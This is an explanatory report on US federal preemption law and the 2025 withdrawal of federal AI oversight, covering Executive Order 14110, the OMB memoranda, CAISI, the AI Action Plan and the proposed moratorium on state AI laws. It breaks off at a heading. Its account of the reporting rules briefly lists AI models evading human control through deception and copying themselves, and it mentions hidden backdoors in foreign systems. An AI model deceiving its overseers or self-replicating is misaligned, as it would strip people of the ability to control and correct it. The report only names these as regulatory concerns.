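# Federal Preemption and the Reduction of AI Regulation in the United States Since 2025

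## How federal law can override state law

Since January 2025 the US federal government has withdrawn most of its own rules for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) and has tried to stop the states from making or enforcing theirs. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI and replaced it with one titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. By December Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws, The Spokesman-Review reported, and Trump then signed an executive order aimed at those laws. The dispute is therefore about both which level of government may regulate AI and whether any level will.

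Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and lawyers were arguing about it long before AI. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan legal and policy analysis, summarizes the usual positions. Supporters of preemption want uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents value policy experiments in the states and state officials' greater accountability to voters.

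### Three forms of preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it even where state law differs. To decide whether a particular federal law displaces a particular state law, courts look to what Congress intended. They recognize three forms of preemption.

Express preemption is the simplest kind, in which Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. When it deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court later relied on those words to stop states from regulating airline fare advertising. How much state law is preempted depends on the statute's wording, and "related to" is very broad. For railroad safety, Congress used the word "covering" instead. Adkins and colleagues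 explain that this wording preempts a state rule only where federal rules substantially subsume the same subject.

Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress appears to have left no room for state law. Even state rules that agree with federal law are then preempted. Nuclear safety is one such field, but courts define these fields narrowly. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the spent fuel, because the state's reason was economic and not about radiation safety. The Court has also refused to infer field preemption merely because federal rules are long and detailed.

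Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, nobody can obey both the federal and the state law. The Court's hypothetical example is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. On this basis, the Court threw out state lawsuits that faulted makers of generic drugs for not adding warnings, because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label exactly. In the second situation, a company could obey both laws, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon this "obstacle" branch, arguing that judges end up enforcing purposes that Congress never wrote down. Theirs was still a minority view when Adkins and colleagues wrote.

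All three forms of preemption require a valid federal law. If Congress has passed no law on a subject and no agency has issued a binding rule, a state law generally has nothing to conflict with. This is awkward for an administration that wants fewer federal rules and no state ones. According to *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI law in 2025 left the administration "to litigate around the edges".

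### Floors, ceilings and traditional state powers

When Congress legislates, it can set either a floor or a ceiling for state requirements. A floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. The federal hazardous waste statute, for example, preserves states' right to impose "more stringent" requirements. A ceiling forbids states to go further. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has held that such wording displaces a state rule even when a slaughterhouse could easily comply with both.

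Sometimes Congress has not made clear whether states may set stricter rules than the federal one, and the answer can depend on why regulators kept the federal rule light. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a state lawsuit claimed that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, partly to keep costs down and partly to let the public get used to airbags. The Supreme Court blocked the lawsuit because it would have taken away that choice, which in effect made the federal rule a ceiling. In 2011 the Court let a similar claim about rear seatbelts go ahead, because regulators had offered carmakers that choice for fairly minor reasons of design and cost.

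Congress can also preempt state rules while imposing few of its own. It has done so before in order to deregulate. The airline statute removed federal controls on fares and routes and barred states from imposing their own, although federal safety regulation continued. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) objects to the ten-year ban on state AI rules proposed in 2025 because the ban would have blocked even state rules that conflicted with no federal law, and offered no oversight in their place.

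Since a 1947 case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court has at times applied a presumption against preemption, which favors the states. Under this presumption, judges should not read a federal law as displacing the states' "historic police powers", their general power to protect health, safety and welfare, unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". Much of what states do about AI, such as consumer protection and civil rights, seems to fall within those powers. But the presumption is not very dependable. The Court has ignored it in a string of cases, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since dropped it in those cases, while one has kept it for areas that states historically regulated. A clearly worded act of Congress would overcome the presumption even where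 it applies.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

One way to strike down state laws does not depend on a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long read that grant as also limiting the states, even when Congress is silent, or "dormant". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes two main rules.

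The first rule bars a state from discriminating against out-of-state businesses in favor of its own. A law that clearly does so will usually be struck down unless the state can show that it serves a legitimate local purpose that no reasonable nondiscriminatory alternative could serve. Few AI laws have this problem, since they treat a developer in Texas and one in California alike.

The second rule applies to laws that are even-handed on their face. Under the Pike balancing test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Challengers have sometimes also argued that a state may not control business conducted wholly outside its borders, even if that business has effects inside the state.

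The pork industry made both arguments to the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. The state imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Court that many ordinary state laws influence behavior elsewhere, and that the older cases the producers cited concerned states deliberately disadvantaging outsiders, for instance by interfering with the prices that out-of-state firms could charge.

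On the balancing test the justices split, and the split matters for anyone who wants to use the test against an AI law.

| Justices | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh that burden against the law's moral and health benefits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | California wins |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in at least some cases | California wins |
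| Barrett | Yes | No | California wins |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for balancing |

Five justices saw a substantial burden and six wanted to keep the balancing test, but California won because the two majorities were not the same justices. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the test survives but that future challengers will need to allege discrimination before a court will apply it. That may overstate how settled the matter is, since six justices supported keeping the test. Still, in its majority opinion the Court called for "extreme caution" before judges strike down a law that voters or legislators have adopted, and lower courts have to take that into account.

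Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the doctrine still threatens some state AI laws. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, so they have a stake in the answer. They cite a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it applied to sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states if the drug eventually reached a Minnesotan. They argue that a state AI law can similarly apply to a developer who trained a model elsewhere and never dealt with anyone in the state. The parallel is imperfect because the Minnesota law set prices, and the Supreme Court singled out price-setting in its account of the older cases.

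Their better argument is that some AI developers may have fewer options than pork farmers for dealing with a state's law. Four of the justices in the pork case stressed that a farmer could change the whole operation, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. A small AI company may be unable to afford any of these options, and a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't readily control where other people use it. The difficulty is smaller for ordinary online services. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in, and that the pork decision supports this. Manatt expects judges to defer often to states that can plausibly describe their laws as consumer protection,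 civil rights or public safety measures. None of the opinions in the pork case settled what happens when two states impose contradictory requirements, which is what opponents of a state patchwork say they fear most.

### Federal money and direct commands

The federal government can also pay states to do what it could not order them to do. *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (Hickey, Adkins et al., 2023) lists four limits on the conditions Congress attaches to its grants. Congress must state the conditions unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The conditions must also relate to the purpose of the grant, and they must not require anything unconstitutional or amount to coercion.

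Two Supreme Court cases show what counts as coercion. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress had withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 drink alcohol. This was less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget, and the Court called the pressure "relatively mild encouragement". In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress had threatened to withhold all federal funding for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, from states that refused to expand it. That funding made up more than a tenth of most states' revenue. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat a "gun to the head", and the Court held it unconstitutional. It is unclear exactly where the limit lies between half a percent and a tenth.

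The requirement that a grant's conditions relate to its purpose is looser. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition on that ground, but two federal trial courts did during Trump's first term, when the Justice Department required recipients of criminal-justice grants to help with immigration enforcement. Both limits are relevant to using broadband grants to pressure states over their AI laws. Critics doubt that broadband funding has much to do with AI regulation.

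Congress cannot give orders to a state government. The Supreme Court established this rule against "commandeering" in 1992, when it struck down a provision that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. Five years later, it held that Congress could not require local police to run background checks on gun buyers. One of the Court's reasons is that if federal officials could conscript state officials, voters would blame the wrong people for the results.

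Preemption also tells states what they may not do, but under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) it is valid only if it regulates private actors. Congress had forbidden states to authorize sports gambling, and the Court struck down the ban because it only gave an order to legislatures, without giving any private person a right or placing any restriction on them. The airline statute is valid, even though its text also begins "no State", because the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to set fares and routes free of state control. Hung thinks the ten-year ban on state AI laws strained the constitutional limits on preemption. A ban that courts could read as giving AI developers a right to operate free of certain state rules would be easier to defend than one that only instructs states.

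### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Within those limits, it is a strong tool for running the executive branch. A president can tell the Justice Department to bring lawsuits, or agencies to review the terms of their grants and start writing regulations.

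A president cannot annul a state statute by executive order alone. State legislators do not work for the president, and an order that rests on no statute or constitutional power is not supreme law that state judges must follow. A president can, however, act indirectly through an agency that Congress has already authorized to make binding rules on a subject. Those rules can preempt state law just as a statute can, as the airbag case shows. The president can prompt the agency to start making rules but cannot give it authority that Congress has not granted.

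This is why the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) judged that the initiatives in the December 2025 order were unlikely to have a legal basis for broad preemption, and advised companies to keep complying with state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, contends that no president or agency can erase those laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The claim is right about presidents but too broad for agencies, because Congress has given some of them rulemaking power that might extend to AI.

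Executive orders are also easy to undo, since any later president can generally revoke one. The previous administration's AI order ended this way in January 2025.

### The 10^26 threshold

Several legislators who want to regulate only the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have identified them by the amount of computing used to train them. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model through simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and engineers can count or estimate these operations. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would take about 116 days.

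The computing threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, is a total for the whole training run. Manatt gives it as operations "per second", but that would measure the speed of the hardware, not the amount of computation. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a small company can be confident of falling below it. Manatt expects federal lawyers to object that the threshold is arbitrary because it covers large American developers and misses smaller ones whose models may be just as risky. The objection has some merit, since computing is only a stand-in for capability, and developers get more capability from the same number of operations as training methods improve.

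After holding nine forums on AI, a bipartisan Senate working group published a roadmap in May 2024 (Center Forward, 2026), but Congress passed no law governing AI that year. By January 2025, states had begun to fill the gap. They enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024, by Perault and Ramaswamy's count, and Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions became one of the most contested.

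## The withdrawal of federal AI oversight rules, 2025

While the states were passing laws, federal oversight of AI rested mostly on Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023. Much of it was a list of assignments for federal agencies. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI models, and other agencies to assess how AI might endanger critical infrastructure. The most disputed part put duties on private companies.

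### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to collect continuing reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

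Companies would have to describe their training runs and how they secured those runs. They would also have to report who held the trained model's parameters, known as weights, and how the weights were protected from theft. They would have to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Owners of large computing clusters would have to report the location and computing power of those clusters.

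The Commerce Department could set the size at which a model or computing cluster was covered. Until it did, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models and at 10^23, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was covered if its machines were linked by a fast enough network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. None of these provisions required a company to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

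Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Several prominent Republicans called this use of the act unlawful, according to Bullock's analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that an emergency statute should not be used for non-emergency purposes unrelated to defense production.

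Bullock thinks the legal objection is weak. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the act for other purposes, such as getting natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. But a permanent reporting duty was new, because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry.

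By January 2025 it had done no more than that with AI. On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September the bureau proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have required companies to report each quarter on the past quarter and on their plans for the next six months. Bullock explains that companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up, and could have faced civil and criminal penalties for refusing.

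The reporting rule was only proposed, however, so it bound nobody. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and Commerce did not finish it before Biden left office. The revocation therefore kept a continuing reporting system from starting. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so another president could try to require reports under the Act as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

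### The revocation and the review of earlier actions

The legal database Counsel Stack records that Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. That order also revoked many other Biden-era directives. The White House's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but Trump signed 14179 three days after 14148, and its text already describes 14110 as "revoked".

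The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not deal with what agencies had already done under them, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out. Executive Order 14179, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), set up a review of those actions. Trump told his White House advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to identify any that might obstruct American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. Trump also gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

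All this had to be "consistent with applicable law", which limits how fast an agency can act. An agency generally has to propose the repeal of a binding regulation, take public comments and give reasons, but it can usually withdraw guidance immediately.

Trump's stated reason was that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". The order also calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not identify a rule that had held a company back, and the reporting requirement is a poor example. Bullock described it as an e-mail or two every few months. Anthropic had asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI had asked for limits on what the government could collect and how it could use the information, but neither objected to mandatory reporting itself.

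The administration had a better argument that Biden's order would lead to more regulation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 later described the order as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order did foreshadow a regulatory regime, whether or not it would have been onerous. Biden had told officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and Bullock, who supported the reporting rule, called that rule an important first step in regulating frontier models.

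Other agencies also withdrew or qualified their guidance on AI. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination laws, removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website, and the Labor Department warned that its AI advice for employers might be out of date. In May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, including a 2024 circular on the algorithmic scores that some employers use to judge workers. These documents explained how the agencies read existing statutes and created no new duties. The Civil Rights Act still forbids discrimination in hiring, whether or not employers use software, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act still covers many background reports on workers. But employers lost an official account of how those laws apply to AI, and workers have less reason to expect the agencies to enforce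 them that way.

The administration did drop one binding rule on AI, an export control called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued it in its last days, and it would have limited shipments of advanced AI chips to most countries. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the under secretary in charge told the Bureau of Industry and Security not to enforce the rule while the bureau prepared to rescind it. Other export controls stayed in place, and the bureau issued a new warning that exporters might need a license to send chips for training AI models if the end user was a military intelligence body.

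### The government's own use of AI

OMB replaced both memoranda on April 3, 2025, but the administration kept much of the policy it inherited. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and its companion, M-25-22, covers how they buy it. The new memoranda bind agencies and regulate private AI companies only through the terms on which the government buys from them.

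M-25-21 sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The many uses presumed to qualify include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding whether someone may keep receiving a federal benefit. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

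An agency that wants to use AI to help decide who stays on a benefit program must test the system under realistic conditions before using it. It must also write an assessment of the system's purpose, data and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system in use, train the staff who operate it, and keep suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision must get a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had 365 days to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

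An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Small, short pilot projects are exempt under certain conditions, as are the intelligence agencies. The memo does not cover AI used as part of a national security system.

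*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found more continuity than change between the two administrations' guidance. Its comparison follows, with dates and wording from the memoranda.

| | Biden-era memoranda | April 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need extra safeguards | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Election infrastructure, and copying a person's likeness without consent | Listed as sensitive uses | Not listed |
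| Deadline for the safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Chief AI officers and public inventories of AI uses | Required | Required |
| American-made AI | Less emphasis | Policy is to maximize its use |

One likely reason for the continuity is that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on the subject, so deleting the old memo without replacing it would have left that duty unmet. The two administrations also agreed on some of the substance. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, treats such memoranda as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures an agency can follow. Several of those principles came from an order that Trump had signed in 2020.

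The administration said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI. In a statement released with the memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a "widening gap" in adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules (White House, 2025). Lawfare, a legal publication, described the new policy as a change of default. The Biden administration had encouraged agencies to experiment with AI under safeguards, while the new administration kept some of the safeguards but expected agencies to use AI to streamline their services.

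Critics concentrated on the purchasing memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, objected that it "all but erases" its predecessor, dropping the earlier testing requirements and terms such as "equity" and "bias". The title also changed, from "responsible" to "efficient" acquisition of AI. Read alone, the memo does require less, but it still directs agencies to consider and mitigate risks to civil rights as appropriate, and to determine before buying whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. If it is, the testing rules in M-25-21 apply. The memo also requires contracts that permanently bar vendors from using an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial models without the agency's consent.

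Agencies determine how much these safeguards achieve. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, describes the 2025 approach as more flexible and more agency-driven than the old one. The officer who promotes AI within an agency can also waive the safeguards there. M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty AI system could not sue under the memo and would have to rely on general law, such as the constitutional right to due process.

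### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tested advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

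The AI Safety Institute had no power to regulate developers, who gave it access to their models under voluntary agreements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not need an act of Congress to rename it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and change its tasks, and doing so removed no binding rules. CAISI stayed in NIST and continued to write voluntary guidelines and test models under such agreements.

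CAISI's priorities changed. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's reporting requirement had also covered cybersecurity and biosecurity, along with the possibility that a model might copy itself and spread. CAISI's list does not mention that possibility, though "such as" allows for it. CAISI's other tasks include looking for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of foreign adversaries and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

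Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and global competition. MacKenzie's announcement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which remained almost intact. Carvao is closer to the truth about the body's purpose, since Lutnick now described it as industry's main point of contact in the government.

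### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published the plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) states that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage ...". The plan is a policy document and repealed nothing by itself. It recommended actions that agencies would have to carry out under their existing powers.

To find more rules to remove, the AI action plan recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ask businesses and the public about federal regulations that hinder AI, News From The States reported. This is a sensible way to find rules that nobody wrote with AI in mind, although the companies with the most to gain from repeal are also the most likely to respond. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion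 from its voluntary AI guidelines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. Opponents of the plan published a rival "People's AI Action Plan".

The plan also sought to discourage state AI regulation through federal funding. It directed OMB to work with agencies that run discretionary AI-related funding programs so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding funds, a passage that R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes. The Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws only weeks earlier. The plan also stated that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not explain how agencies should tell a prudent law from a burdensome one. The instruction was subject to applicable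 law, so an agency could apply it only where Congress had left it some discretion over a grant. The plan did not invalidate any state law. Trump turned to funding conditions again in the December 2025 order.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the plan but warned that a future administration could easily undo much of it. It wanted Congress to pass legislation that included preemption, because more than 1,000 AI-related measures were then pending around the country, though most such proposals never become law.

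### The Rytr order

The plan also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the first result was the FTC's decision to set aside its final order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant.

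The FTC had brought that case in September 2024. According to GALA's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action*, the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool could write customer reviews unrelated to what the user had typed in or experienced, and that these reviews could deceive people. The FTC called this an unfair practice and accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later Trump's FTC chairman, dissented from both the complaint and the settlement.

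A year later, on December 22, 2025, the commission voted 2-0 to set the order aside. In the FTC's announcement, consumer protection director Christopher Mufarrige said that condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" was inconsistent with the law. This argument has some merit, since a general writing tool has many honest uses and the person who posts a fake review is the more obvious wrongdoer. The commission's earlier majority could reply that a tool that invents details its user never supplied will tend to produce false reviews whatever the user intends, and that the settlement banned only the review service.

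The FTC also said the old order violated Trump's executive order and the Action Plan, though neither document could make a settlement unlawful. The commission acted under its own Rule 3.72(b), which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, lets it reopen a final order when the public interest or changed circumstances warrant it. The commission cited the public interest and also concluded that the 2024 complaint had not alleged facts that amounted to a violation of the FTC Act.

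The order bound only Rytr, so setting it aside lifted a ban on a single company. The FTC Act's prohibition on unfair and deceptive practices still covers every AI company within the commission's jurisdiction, and the FTC said it would continue to pursue companies that use AI to break the law or mislead consumers about what their AI can do. But the commission gave up the theory behind the case, under which a toolmaker could be liable for what its customers might do.

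### The SANDBOX Act

The president could revoke orders, and agencies could withdraw guidance or reopen old cases, but neither could exempt a company from a federal regulation unless a statute allowed it. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed such a statute, the SANDBOX Act. It would have let companies developing or using AI ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive federal rules that hindered them. Each waiver would have lasted two years and could have been renewed for a total of up to ten years. Applicants would have had to describe the risks to consumers and how they planned to reduce them.

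Regulators call this arrangement a sandbox because a company can try out a product under supervision before the ordinary rules apply. Cruz argued that outdated regulations were slowing AI down. A trial can show whether a rule serves any purpose when software does the work, which regulators might otherwise have to guess. But some of the rules a company would most like to avoid protect the people it would test the product on, and a ten-year waiver seems too long to count as a trial.

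Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. It would have allowed waivers only of federal rules, so a company with a waiver would still have had to obey state AI laws.

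## The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, May to July 2025

In May 2025, four months before Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the center of Trump's agenda. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it. Cruz spent June rewriting the moratorium for the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

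### What the House clause barred

Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The ban would have lasted ten years from the date the bill became law. States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced them until 2035.

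The definitions made the ban very broad. An AI model was any software component that uses AI technology to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs, and an AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition did not require any use of AI, and it seems to cover ordinary credit scores, which lenders have used for decades. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the same definition in the Senate's version could stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms, self-driving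 vehicles and the models behind utility rates.

The House did exempt some laws. One exemption had three parts:

- The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline things like permits and zoning in a way that helps people adopt it.
- The law could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, documentation or civil liability. The exceptions were requirements under federal law and those in a "generally applicable law" that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
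- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

A separate exemption covered any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

Supporters took this to mean that the ban would not block general laws. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* described the ban as covering laws that specifically target AI. But the House text joined the three parts with "and". Read literally, a general consumer protection law would have qualified only if its main purpose was also to promote AI, which is not the main purpose of any such law. A court might have avoided that result by holding that a general law does not regulate AI, but a state attorney general would have had to win that argument before enforcing the law.

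The ban would have worked as its supporters intended against the Colorado AI Act. It would have blocked the act because the act put duties specifically on AI systems used in important decisions and carried no criminal penalty. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* also concluded that the act would have been blocked. An older state law that forbids discrimination in hiring by any method would probably have survived.

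Utah's much lighter law required businesses to disclose when a consumer was dealing with generative AI. The ban would have blocked this rule too, because it applies only to AI and the House clause made no exception for requirements that cost little to meet.

Fortune (2025), citing a count by the watchdog group Public Citizen, reported that half the states had enacted laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns. If a court agreed that these laws regulated AI and not just campaigning, the ban would have let states keep prosecuting deceptive deepfakes as crimes but stopped them from collecting civil fines. States would then have had a reason to replace civil fines with criminal penalties, even though the bill was meant to reduce regulation.

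The criminal exemption was a late addition. The original wording, which Hung quotes, covered any state law "regulating" AI and did not mention interstate commerce. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium 29 to 24 on May 14, after rejecting a Democratic amendment to remove it, according to Inside Global Tech. The full House passed the revised bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

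### The Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The procedure prevents a filibuster and restricts amendments, according to the official summary in the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). Few Democrats were likely to vote for a ban on state AI laws, so a reconciliation bill was the obvious place for one.

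In exchange, the Senate limits what such a bill may contain. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, the Byrd rule bars provisions that do not affect the budget or whose budgetary effect is incidental to their main policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep one that does.

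The House clause fit poorly with the Byrd Rule. It shared a section with $500 million for modernizing the Commerce Department's own computer systems, and Colorado's regulation of hiring software had no bearing on that work. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, explains the one way around this problem, which was that the ban could stay if it was a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending.

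So Cruz had to attach the ban to a grant, since a flat ban covering every state has almost nothing to do with the budget. A grant condition is a budget matter, but it covers only the states that take the grant. The Senate spent much of June arguing over whether Cruz had found a way to cover every state with a budget measure.

### The broadband money

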